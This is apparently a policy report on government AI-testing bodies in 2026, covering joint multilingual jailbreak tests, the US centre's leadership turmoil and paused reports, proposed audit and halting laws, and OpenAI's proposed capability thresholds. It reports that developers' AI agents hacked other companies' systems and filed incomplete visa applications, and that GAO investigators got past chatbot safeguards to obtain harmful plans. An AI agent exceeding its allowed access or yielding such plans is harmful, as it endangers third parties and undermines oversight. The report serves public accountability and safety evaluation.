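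France and South Korea have laws on AI, but their institutes do not enforce them against frontier developers. In France that power belongs to the European Commission. In South Korea the science ministry enforces the AI law that took effect in January 2026, and the institute gives the ministry technical support.

#### China

China's closest counterpart is the China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025. It brings together existing institutions, including Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and mainly represents Chinese experts in discussions with other countries. Several of its members test models, but the association is not a government laboratory with its own testing programme.

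Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator, in practice before launch. Under a 2024 technical document, they are expected to prepare at least 2,000 test questions and show that the model refuses at least 95 per cent of those it should not answer. Britain, the United States and the EU have no such compulsory check before release. But much of China's check concerns political and other banned content, so a model could pass and still be able to carry out a serious cyber attack.

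### The international network

Government institutes from nine countries and the EU's AI Office held the first meeting of their international network in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024. The countries were Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China and India were not members. The American institute became the network's first chair, and the members agreed to work on common testing methods and on the risks of AI-generated content.

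In December 2025 the members dropped "safety institutes" from the group's name and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The new name describes its work fairly well. The network can't examine a company or enforce a standard, and since the change it has concentrated on methods, including guidance on automated tests that it published in July 2026.

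### How method changed the joint results

The network has carried out three joint testing exercises. The first, for the San Francisco meeting, used Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model from Meta. Staff from the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested the model's general academic knowledge, its performance in several languages, and how often it gave answers that a supplied text did not support. This exercise was a pilot to find out whether institutes in different countries could run the same test and compare the results.

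In early 2025, Singapore led the second exercise, which tested whether safeguards work equally well in different languages. The participants tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu. They translated more than 6,000 prompts on privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. Safeguards were generally somewhat weaker in languages other than English, and jailbreaks were among the categories in which the models did worst.

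The size of the gap depended partly on who scored the answers. An AI model and human speakers of each language both judged them, and they did not always agree. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers in English and 1,000 in another language, and 100 in each set are harmful. An AI judge wrongly flags 18 harmless answers in each language, but catches 90 of the harmful ones in English and only 60 in the other language. The judge would report harmful answers in 10.8 per cent of cases in English and 7.8 per cent in the other language. The model would then seem safer in the language that the judge understood less well, although the true rate was 10 per cent in both.

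Translation can cause a similar error. A literal translation of an English request may sound so odd that the model gives a confused answer, which a tester could mistake for a refusal. The participants recommended adapting translations to local culture, giving human reviewers clearer instructions, and checking the AI judge before relying on its scores. These results are more useful than the ranking of the two models, which developers have since replaced.

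The third exercise, published in July 2025, covered AI agents. Singapore led tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, while UK AISI led tests on cybersecurity. The participants tested open-weight and closed models on public tasks and focused on methodological problems rather than the models' scores.

Agents are harder to compare than chatbots because an agent can avoid doing harm by failing at its task. If it never opens a customer file, it cannot leak the contents, and a test that counts only leaks would record this as safe behaviour. Differences in tools or in the number of permitted steps can therefore affect a safety score as much as a capability score. Reviewers have to read the record of what the agent did, which takes longer when the test is run in ten languages.

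The American institute helped lead the first exercise but is not listed as a participant in the other two, which involved the European Commission, Kenya and seven other countries. Its absence makes the exercises less useful for pre-deployment evaluation, since most frontier models come from American companies. The network's methods could still save time in a short testing window if the institutes with access to unreleased models use them.

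## April to November 2026: who directs the US centre and what it may publish

The US centre lost two directors between April and July 2026. In June, White House officials reportedly told it to pause its public reports on AI models. By November it had a new name and an acting head, and its staff had reportedly been asked to report informally to a White House office.

### Three heads in four months

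The Commerce Department first chose Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, to lead CAISI, but he lasted four days. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reported on 23 April that the department had picked Chris Fall instead while Burns was still completing the hiring formalities. A department official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said only that the department had decided to go in a different direction.

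According to Transformer, the White House stepped in to remove Burns, partly out of hostility to Anthropic. The company had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and Pentagon head Pete Hegseth had declared it a supply-chain risk. The department did not confirm this motive but offered no other, so it is the most likely explanation. Burns would have overseen tests of a recent employer's models, which was a fair objection to him, but the department did not raise it, and the British institute has hired senior staff from the companies it tests.

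Fall had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. He led CAISI during the May agreements and the dispute over Fable 5. On 20 July the department confirmed that he was resigning, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. The department gave no reason, according to Quartz (2026), and a spokesperson for the president declined to comment.

A Commerce official told Axios that Fall's appointment had always been temporary. That is hard to reconcile with the department's April statement, which called him "the next Director" and mentioned no time limit. But the official also said that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, had spent several weeks reviewing candidates, so the department was probably looking for a successor before Fall's resignation became public.

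Raman became acting director. He had joined NIST only on 30 June, after serving as dean of engineering at Purdue University. The department expected to name a permanent director "in the coming weeks", but according to the Associated Press article *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), the centre still had none on 8 November, almost sixteen weeks later. Testing continued, at least in July. But Raman also has to run the rest of NIST, so he probably has little time to argue for the centre when departments compete over who tests what.

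### The halt to public reports

On 9 June the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out the executive order of 2 June. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relays the Journal's account, names National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of those officials. The reported reason was growing concern that people could misuse models such as Mythos for cyber attacks or biological weapons. CAISI was to continue testing models and working with other agencies.

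The White House did not confirm the instruction. Its spokeswoman, Liz Huston, told the Journal only that "numerous agencies" were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

Rivalry may have mattered as well as security. The Journal described the June order as a win for Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and some officials thought it gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. Nine days later, Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported a clash between Cairncross and Bessent.

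The instruction's wording is not public, so outsiders can only infer its scope from what CAISI published afterwards. CAISI (2026) completed its assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on 8 July, and the joint British and American results on Kimi K3, also Chinese, came out on 23 July. The pause therefore seems to have applied only to American models or allowed exceptions for Chinese ones.

The centre appears to have last published assessments devoted to American models in 2024, so the pause did not end a regular series, but it ruled out new reports just as models like Mythos made them more useful. Three days after the Journal's article, the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The head of its export-control bureau later suggested to Congress that CAISI had done the analysis, but members had no public CAISI report to check this against.

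In October the centre helped issue practices for AI incidents, and in November it published a draft on measuring uplift. The Associated Press's report that month that the centre had stopped publishing its research was therefore too broad. But both documents are guidance for others, and neither gives results for a particular model.

The pause was supposed to last while agencies implemented the June order. The order's last fixed deadline was 1 August, and the White House said it had finished the voluntary review framework on time. But officials may regard the work as unfinished because the agencies have to maintain the classified benchmark, which would leave the pause with no clear end.

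### Questions from Congress

On 30 June, Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, wrote to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. In the letter, which his office published in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), he asked them to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He accepted that the NSA's expertise was critical and that foreign states might steal or sabotage American technology. But he argued that published findings help later researchers, and that CAISI's report on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe models. He wanted the NSA and CAISI to work together.

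Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 13 August. He asked:

- why the White House had removed Burns and Fall, why CAISI had taken down information on its testing agreements, and why officials had blocked its reports;
- how the department would respond to Kimi K3's weak safeguards and prevent cyber incidents involving later Chinese models;
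- how it would measure and reduce the risks of Chinese open-weight models while CAISI had no permanent director;
- whether CAISI would test future Chinese models for propaganda and censorship.

Khanna wanted answers by 1 September. In November, the Associated Press mentioned the questions from Congress but did not mention a reply. The White House did not answer the AP's own specific questions about the centre.

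Khanna cited public reports that the White House had ousted Fall, but the department said Fall had resigned. Khanna also presented the missing results on propaganda as part of the recent turmoil at CAISI, but CAISI had already left political content out of its DeepSeek V4 Pro report in May, before the pause. The AI Action Plan asked for evaluations of such content only "as appropriate", so officials had plenty of discretion.

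### What could be published safely

There are good security reasons to withhold parts of a test report, because an attacker could learn from them which model to use for a particular job and how to get past its filters.

But these reasons justify removing details, not whole reports. The British institute published Mythos Preview's results on simulated networks in April and May, and developers describe dangerous capabilities in their own system cards. CAISI itself published cyber results for two Chinese models in July. Those reports could be more useful to an attacker than a report on a closed American model, because anyone can run the Chinese models without a developer's filters. Officials could reply that attackers can test a downloadable model themselves, so they learn less from a report. Even so, the July reports show that the administration did not consider publishing cyber scores too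 dangerous in every case.

Without public reports, a hospital choosing an AI agent cannot learn from a government tester how easily attackers could hijack it, and researchers cannot find mistakes in the tests. Everyone outside government has to rely more on the developers' own accounts or on British results. Secrecy also hurts the government politically. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argues that weakened agencies, contradictory policies and susceptibility to outside interests have undermined trust in the administration's oversight of AI. People who distrust the officials in charge might still trust results they can check.

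The table lists suggestions for what the centre could publish about an American model. "At release" means when the public can use the model, because publishing a report earlier could reveal an unannounced product.

| Part of the report | When to publish | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Model version, test dates, type of access and token budget | At release | Readers need these to interpret the scores |
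| Scores on public benchmarks, with margins of error | At release | Others can repeat the tests |
| Success on cyber ranges, without the route the model took | At release | UK AISI already publishes such results |
| How often known hijacking attacks work | At release | Customers need this to choose and protect an agent |
| A new jailbreak or software weakness | After the developer has fixed it | Earlier publication would help attackers |
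| Biology and chemistry results | A general conclusion only | Details could help someone planning harm |
| Private test tasks | After the centre stops using them, if they are harmless | Developers could train models on them |
| Classified findings | Not at all, though the centre could disclose that a test took place | They could expose intelligence sources or methods |

Much of a typical report would raise no security problem. CAISI's 21-page report on GLM-5.2, for example, describes the history of the developer, Z.ai, and its $105 million revenue in 2025, lists the sources of CAISI's data and compares the model with earlier ones. A report on an American model would need a further check for trade secrets and classified information. The reviewers should have a deadline, because otherwise they could block a report by never finishing the check.

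### The White House Accord

The administration's autumn changes followed several incidents in which AI agents acted outside their tests. OpenAI and Anthropic had reported that their agents hacked into other companies' systems. Anthropic's agents also submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website between May and August, according to a New York Times report cited by MeriTalk (2026).

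On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to work with "independent auditors", who would assess whether AI systems behave as their designers intended. They also promised to try to prevent their tools from hacking or entering computer systems in unintended ways (Hindustan Times, *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*, 2026).

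The Accord is voluntary, although Trump called it "morally binding". The law firm Arnold & Porter says in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that such commitments can gradually shape expectations of reasonable conduct, including for companies that did not sign. A court might therefore take the Accord into account, but enforcing it this way would be slow and uncertain. By November the administration had not said how it would monitor what the companies did.

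The audits also raise the question of what the US centre is for. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology group, told the Associated Press that the role of government testing becomes unclear if companies set up their own evaluations or hire outside firms. A government tester still has the advantage of not needing the companies' fees, and it can bring in people with classified knowledge. But a company can limit either kind of tester's access.

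### The new vocabulary and the name CAISSI

On the same day as the Accord, Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which replaces "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in federal documents. "We don’t want to hear artificial because it’s not artificial," he said, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. The order does not change any law or existing contract, and it sets no duties for private companies and no penalties. By the following day, NIST, the centre's parent agency, had retitled its AI topic page *Super intelligence* (2017).

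The centre became CAISSI some time between then and 8 November, when the Associated Press described the change as recent. The 2025 renaming came with a new list of tasks, but this one seems to have changed only the name, as the duties on the centre's official page are close to those Lutnick gave it in June 2025.

The order also gave Kratsios 60 days, until 28 November, to send Trump a proposed legal definition of "super intelligence" and to assess whether it should replace the existing definition of AI. This part of the order could matter more, because a narrower or broader definition could change which products existing laws cover. The order does not say whether the proposal will be public, and only Congress can put it into law.

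Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"* (2026) lists the laws behind NIST's work on AI standards among those the proposal could affect. It also warns that the wording of federal documents may no longer match that of international standards and state laws. This would be inconvenient for a centre that writes guidelines for others to adopt, because a foreign reader might not realise when a NIST guideline on "SI" covers the same systems as an international standard on "AI".

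### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's work on AI. It reports directly to him and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Its four leaders are:

- Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who chairs it;
- Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, a vice chair;
- Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission;
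- Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management.

None of them comes from the Commerce Department, which runs the US centre.

The Force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that Clayton and Cairncross lead a working group on the Accord, while Michael is responsible for a system through which developers warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The Force also agreed to commission a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". CAISI's 2025 task list omitted loss of control, so the summer's incidents seem to have brought the subject back into federal policy.

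The Force has 120 days to make its recommendations. Stan counts from the adoption of the charter, which puts the deadline on 12 February 2027. Counting from Trump's announcement would put it on 1 February.

It is unclear whether the Force will propose binding rules. The White House said members did not discuss new laws or rules at the first meeting. Two days later, Clayton said in a television interview that Americans wanted to know "the government is the cop on the beat". MeriTalk reports that he cited the visa applications as a reason the Force was considering mandatory incident reports.

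Michael's system could also duplicate existing reporting arrangements. In practices issued in October, the centre, the NSA and CISA already ask developers to report incidents voluntarily to the centre and to an NSA unit. A third place to report would waste time during an emergency unless the agencies shared the reports quickly.

Amos Toh of the Brennan Center told the Associated Press that putting Clayton and Michael in charge treats AI safety as a national security matter. He said this approach calls for secrecy and executive discretion, and overshadows consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. This criticism is a little weaker because Ferguson is also one of the leaders, and his commission enforces consumer protection law. But the Force's two known operational jobs, monitoring the Accord and collecting incident reports, went to Clayton, Cairncross and Michael, who all hold security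 or defence posts.

### The reporting line to the White House

Two former government officials told the Associated Press that centre staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The officials knew about the continuing discussions and spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The article does not identify the office or the person who made the request. According to the headline, staff are already reporting there, which goes slightly further than the request described in the text. The account is plausible, but it rests on these two anonymous sources.

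The centre answers to the commerce secretary through NIST's director, so it has never been independent of politicians, although the Associated Press calls it an independent division of the Commerce Department and it may be independent of the companies it tests. The White House reportedly removed Burns and halted the public reports even though it had no formal control over the centre. Having the centre report directly to the White House would make such intervention easier, because it would bypass both Raman and Lutnick.

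Critics worry that officials could alter or suppress the centre's findings to please the technology industry. The June pause supports the concern about suppression, since White House officials reportedly decided what the public could see. No public evidence shows that they changed a result, but a change would be hard to detect while the reports are secret, and an informal arrangement may leave no record of who asked for it.

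Others see an opportunity for the centre to gain prominence and perhaps money. People around the president largely decided what happened to Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, with little influence from CAISI. With a direct line to those people, the centre could show them test results before they act. There is less reason to expect more money, because Congress sets the centre's budget and the White House can only ask for an increase.

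A tester can be close to political leaders without losing credibility. The British institute's chief technology officer advises the prime minister, but the institute still publishes results that embarrass developers and sometimes itself. The American arrangement is more worrying because it combines closeness to political leaders with secrecy.

So far, the White House's actions fit the critics' reading better. It reportedly removed a director and stopped reports. The June order gave important testing work to the NSA, and the autumn plans gave incident reporting to the Force. The centre had not become visibly more prominent by 2 December, when the security agencies issued their warning about AI and cryptography without it. Public reports on American models, including unfavourable ones, would be the best evidence that the White House wants the centre's findings and not just control over them.

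## Proposals for the US centre's powers and place in government

Congress pays for the US centre but has never passed a law establishing it, so a commerce secretary can rename it, shrink it or close it. In 2026 members of both parties tried to change that. Most of the House proposals came from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican and computer engineer, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. An earlier bill for a similar centre never became law, although a House committee approved it in September 2024 and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI endorsed it, according to the House Science Committee's *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024).

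### Four bills

| Proposal | Main change | Money for the centre | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of AI Innovation Act (Senate) | Puts the centre into law, with voluntary standards | – | Introduced on 26 February; no sign of a committee vote |
| AI Security and Innovation Act (House) | Puts the centre into law inside NIST and renames it | $20m a year, 2027 to 2032 | Approved in committee on 25 June; no sign of a floor vote |
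| Great American AI Act (House draft) | Sets up the centre outside NIST and has it license private auditors | $100m a year, 2027 to 2029 | Never introduced as one bill; split into 11 |
| FRONTIER Act (House) | Creates an under secretary who licenses auditors, and lets the commerce secretary halt a model | – | Introduced on 23 July; in committee while Trahan rewrites it |

The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any of these bills not enacted by then will expire. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate in November. Democrats will decide which bills come to a vote from January, but will lack the two-thirds majorities needed to override a presidential veto.

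The Senate bill has two sponsors from each party. According to MeriTalk, it would also have NIST set up teams to attack AI systems and teams to defend them, and develop ways to detect AI-generated content. Maria Cantwell, one of the sponsors, is the senior Democrat on the Senate commerce committee and will probably chair it from January, so a new version would have a good chance of a hearing.

The House Science Committee unanimously approved the AI Security and Innovation Act, which would authorise $20 million a year for the centre. Obernolte called that amount "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right figure, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Transformer attributes the withdrawal to a House rule that stopped the committee from exceeding a ceiling set by the appropriators.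 The $20 million would be twice the centre's 2026 appropriation but less than a quarter of what the think tank IFP estimated the centre needs for its existing tasks. Congress would still have to provide the money each year.

#### The Great American AI Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a 269-page draft that Obernolte and Trahan released on 4 June, would give the centre's director 27 duties. These range from testing foreign models to listing the occupations that most need AI training, so $100 million might be less adequate than it seems. The centre could also charge fees to auditors and large developers, and pay technical experts up to the vice president's salary. The section that establishes the centre would expire after three years.

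The director would take part in any White House process on AI policy and could send assessments directly to the National Security Council. But the centre could not publish information from a developer without the developer's consent, and no government could use that information to regulate the developer. These restrictions would encourage companies to share information. They could also let companies block reports, if the companies successfully argued that the restrictions cover the results of tests on models they had supplied.

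The draft met opposition over a different provision, a three-year ban on state laws that regulate how companies develop AI. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the co-chairs of a House commission on AI, including Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". Two technology trade groups supported the draft. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

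The sponsors then split the draft into separate bills for different committees. In September none had reached the House floor, but Obernolte still hoped to recombine them for a vote in December, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

#### The FRONTIER Act and its revision

The safety rules went into the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. As introduced, the act does not mention the US centre. It gives most of the work to a new under secretary of commerce for AI security, whom the commerce secretary would appoint.

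| Developer | Size over the previous three years | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Any frontier developer | – | Publish a report with each new model; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Revenue above $50m and at least $1bn spent on AI development | Also publish a safety plan and hire an outside auditor each year to check compliance |
| Very large | Revenue above $5bn and at least $10bn spent on AI development | Also hire a licensed assessor to judge whether the plan is good enough |

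The third row matters because a developer can fully comply with a weak safety plan. The bill does not require a government test before release, although the under secretary could order an extra assessment at any time.

After the elections, Trahan began rewriting the bill and considered going ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that her version would override only state laws less strict than the federal law and would expand incident reporting. It would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. It is unclear whether her version would keep the power to halt a model.

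### Inside NIST, elsewhere in Commerce, or in another department

The sponsors of the Senate bill and the Science Committee's chairman, Brian Babin, support a voluntary centre. Developers have been willing to show unfinished models to NIST, which can't punish them, and five had agreements with the centre by May 2026. Transformer argues that a legal basis would protect the centre from a hostile administration and help it attract staff. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI expects that under the House bill the centre would do much the same work, "maybe a little bit better".

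Legal status would make the centre harder to close, but it would not by itself have stopped officials from pausing its reports in June. It also would not have given the centre more influence over Fable 5 or GPT-5.6.

In the Great American AI Act, Obernolte and Trahan proposed a separate agency within the Commerce Department. Its director would not have to go through the head of NIST, who by November was also running the centre. A seat in White House discussions could have mattered in June, when advisers argued over Fable 5 and the centre's findings seem to have had little influence. But the agency would still answer to the commerce secretary, and it would be less clearly separate from the export-control bureau than NIST is. Developers might then worry more about how the department would use a bad result.

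Two people told Transformer that some lawmakers have privately discussed moving the centre to the Energy Department, the State Department or the War Department (the administration's name for the Pentagon). The article does not name the lawmakers, and none of the four bills would make such a move. The AI Security and Innovation Act comes closest, as its amended text would allow but not require the secretary to study a transfer (House Science Committee, 2026).

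The argument for moving the centre out of Commerce is that a department responsible for economic growth has a reason to play down dangers in a profitable product. Of the three alternatives, Energy, State and the Pentagon, Energy seems the best. It has supercomputers, an agreement with AI companies on using them, and experience with nuclear secrets. Ten of its national laboratories already belong to the TRAINS Taskforce. State's diplomacy would help arrange joint tests abroad but not run them. The Pentagon knows more about military uses, but it declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in 2026 and would have trouble presenting itself as a neutral tester of that company's models. All three would probably publish less than NIST would if NIST were free to publish.

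### Licensed private auditors

Obernolte and Trahan want private firms to do most of the checking. The US centre has about 30 staff, while private firms can pay market salaries and charge developers for the work. Sam Liccardo, a Democrat whose district includes much of Silicon Valley, told Saxena's audience that both large developers and safety advocates support outside audits, so Congress could act on them quickly.

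Under the FRONTIER Act, a firm seeking a licence as an assessor would give the under secretary a plan of its test methods and show that it was independent of the AI industry. Once licensed, it could demand access to the records, staff and systems it needed from the developer that hired it. It would report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. The developer would have 14 days to explain its response and 30 days to publish a redacted copy of the report. An assessor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours.

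The bill sets no penalty for rejecting an assessor's advice. A more basic problem is that developers would choose and pay their own assessors. Only a few companies meet the bill's definition of very large, so an assessor that lost one client might lose much of its income. The bill bans payments that depend on the result of the yearly compliance audit, but a company could still hire a more lenient assessor for the next one.

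The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, collect a fee from companies that chose to join, and assign an auditor to each job. The proposal borrows from the auditing of public companies' accounts, in which an independent board oversees the auditors. The paper also argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened independent agencies, so Congress should not rely on an agency to do all the testing.

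Assigning auditors is a good idea, but voluntary membership would let the companies with the most to hide stay out. Assigning auditors would work better alongside the FRONTIER Act's legal requirement to have an audit.

In October, the Federation of American Scientists proposed that federally funded research centres check the NSA's classified benchmark. It modelled the proposal on FedRAMP, the federal scheme in which outside assessors examine cloud services before officials approve them. The research centres depend on the agencies that sponsor them, so they are better suited to checking a classified test for errors than to challenging a government decision.

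#### State laws

Existing state laws raise the question of how much Congress should leave to the states. California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they use outside assessors and to disclose how much those assessors took part in evaluating a new model. Unlike the FRONTIER Act, it would not require them to hire an auditor. Illinois also has a law on frontier AI safety. Trahan's office told Saxena that the Great American AI Act would have brought the California, Illinois and New York laws under federal control.

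The FRONTIER Act as introduced would stop states from imposing new audit duties on developers, so no state could require better audits if the federal ones proved weak. Trahan's revision would allow stricter state audits.

### A power to halt a release

In June 2026, the government used a law written for exports to stop two models, which is the best argument for a proper halting power with a written standard and a way to appeal. Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act contains such a power, and the bill has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Lau and colleagues report that Leadership Now Project, a business leaders' group, also wants the government to be able to halt the deployment of catastrophically dangerous models.

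The commerce secretary could act against an imminent catastrophic risk, such as a cyber attack that might kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The procedure has several steps:

- The secretary makes a preliminary determination and issues a provisional order, usually after giving the developer a chance to fix the problem.
- The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the secretary must decide within 30 days of the request.
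- The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most.
- A final order needs a written finding and lasts 90 days, but the secretary can renew it.
- The developer can challenge a final order in a federal court in Washington.

Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

The link to testing is weak. Before making a final finding, the secretary must carry out a technical assessment using any relevant methods the department has published. No assessment is needed if the department has published no such methods, or if the order is provisional.

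The bill would also make this procedure the only way for the government, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would rule out some uses of export controls, but perhaps not the June order. Part of the order's legal basis was the danger that foreign military intelligence would get the models, and a secretary could argue that this is a different reason from imminent catastrophic risk.

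#### The case against compulsory testing

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute opposes prior approval and criticised the White House's August framework as a form of licensing. His book *Permissionless Innovation* (2014) argues that people should generally be free to try new technologies unless someone can show that serious harm will follow. Applied to AI models, this would put the burden of proof on the government instead of the developer. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports narrower objections from industry to the Great American AI Act's audits and data-sharing rules.

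Thierer's position is strongest where the tests are unreliable. Government testers have set impossible tasks and have missed abilities because their token budgets were too small. A compulsory test with such faults could needlessly delay a useful model. The argument is weaker for the largest developers, which can afford audits and whose models have already attacked outside organisations. A voluntary system also did not protect Anthropic from losing two products overnight.

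### The five designs and the events of 2026

The first row of the table describes what happened in 2026. The other rows are estimates of what would have happened under each design.

| Design | Access to unreleased models | Published results | Release decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary centre in NIST | Yes, from developers that agreed | None on American models after the June pause | Little influence |
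| Separate Commerce agency | About the same | Probably none | Some influence, if the director had a seat in White House talks |
| Energy, War or State Department | About the same, with better classified facilities at Energy and War | Probably none | Little influence |
| Licensed private auditors | Yes, at the largest developers | Yes, in redacted form | Indirect, by alerting the commerce secretary |
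| Regulator that can halt a release | Only if the law also gave it access | Final orders and the reasons for lifting an order | Yes |

Private audits would probably have done the most to get findings published. Officials could tell the US centre's staff to pause their reports, but the FRONTIER Act would legally require developers to publish their assessors' findings. Congress could get much of the same benefit by requiring the centre to publish its reports, wherever in government it is placed.

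A halting power might have kept Fable 5 on the market, because on the public evidence Amazon's findings about the model fell far short of the threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. If the secretary had issued an order anyway, it could have ended without judicial review, since the June controls lasted only 18 days and courts could not normally review an order before it became final. Congress would have received a copy of the order within three days, but the public would have seen only the written reasons for lifting it.

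GPT-5.6 is harder to judge because OpenAI agreed to the government's request. Legal powers do not guarantee that a body will use them. The EU's AI Office can legally order access to models and restrict them, but by December it had not publicly ordered access to any.

### Tests without a developer's consent

Some government testing needs no new law. In spring 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out investigations for Congress, tested Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok without the companies' knowledge. Its investigators used two scenarios, one about an attack on people and one about an attack on infrastructure, and tried each on two of the chatbots.

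All four chatbots refused requests, removed information or suspended an account. The investigators still got past the safeguards and obtained usable information from each one in less than 12 hours, according to MeriTalk (2026). GAO published the results on 18 November but withheld the prompts and methods and did not reveal which chatbot had produced which result.

The findings support only the conclusion that a determined user could get harmful help from products on sale at the time. GAO agreed with Anthropic that there were too few trials for statistical significance and that the results could not be used to rank the chatbots. According to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026), Anthropic also pointed out that GAO had not measured what its investigators could have achieved without AI. The objection is fair because the investigators also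 used outside sources and their own experience.

One company said that, of more than 300 prompts, about a third led to harmless answers, a third to refusals and a third to safer suggestions. Kevin Walsh of GAO replied that the investigators still got what they wanted. His reply is convincing as far as safeguards are concerned, because an attacker can keep trying after a refusal.

The US centre could run similar tests with ordinary accounts, but they can't reach an unreleased model or show what a model could do without its safeguards. They are also slow. By the time GAO published, OpenAI had a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, which the company said refused the prompts behind three answers that had broken its policies.

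Unlike the centre, GAO works for Congress, so the White House could not order it to pause its report. Senator Maggie Hassan, who requested the tests, expects to chair the Senate's homeland security committee from January. She plans an early hearing on AI safety and is considering a requirement for more rigorous testing.

### OpenAI's capability thresholds

In November OpenAI proposed limits on how capable AI systems may become relative to people. A developer could exceed each limit only after showing that it had sufficient safeguards. OpenAI wants to base the limits on perplexity, which it calls its "closest approximation of model IQ", and on other evaluations.

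Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If a passage has N tokens and the model gave probability pᵢ to the token that actually came at position i, then:

perplexity = e^(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N)

A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4. Lower is better.

Companies' perplexity figures are hard to compare because their models divide text into tokens differently. If one model splits a passage into 250 tokens and has a perplexity of 4, and another splits it into 125 longer tokens and has a perplexity of 16, both gave the whole passage the same probability and so predicted it equally well. A common standard would need to use the same text for every model and a score that doesn't depend on how the text is split, such as a score per character.

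OpenAI has published its own perplexity figures over time, but its proposal does not specify who would measure them. Developers should not do it alone, because a company close to a threshold would have a strong reason to choose a favourable text. The US centre would be a sensible choice because it could keep the test passages secret, so that no model had trained on them, and it has experience comparing models from different companies. It would need access to each closed model's probabilities, which developers could refuse under a voluntary agreement. It could measure open-weight models, including Chinese ones, without the developers' permission.

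Perplexity would also not measure some of what makes a model dangerous. UK AISI found that the same model could complete much longer cyber attacks with a larger token budget, but a larger budget doesn't change the model's perplexity. A threshold based mainly on prediction could therefore be too high for a model with good tools and plenty of computing power.

For the first threshold, OpenAI wants developers to show that people can still monitor their models. UK AISI has done related work in its tests of GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning and is probably the government body best qualified to judge this condition. But it too needs developers' consent, and in September the White House asked two developers to make it wait.
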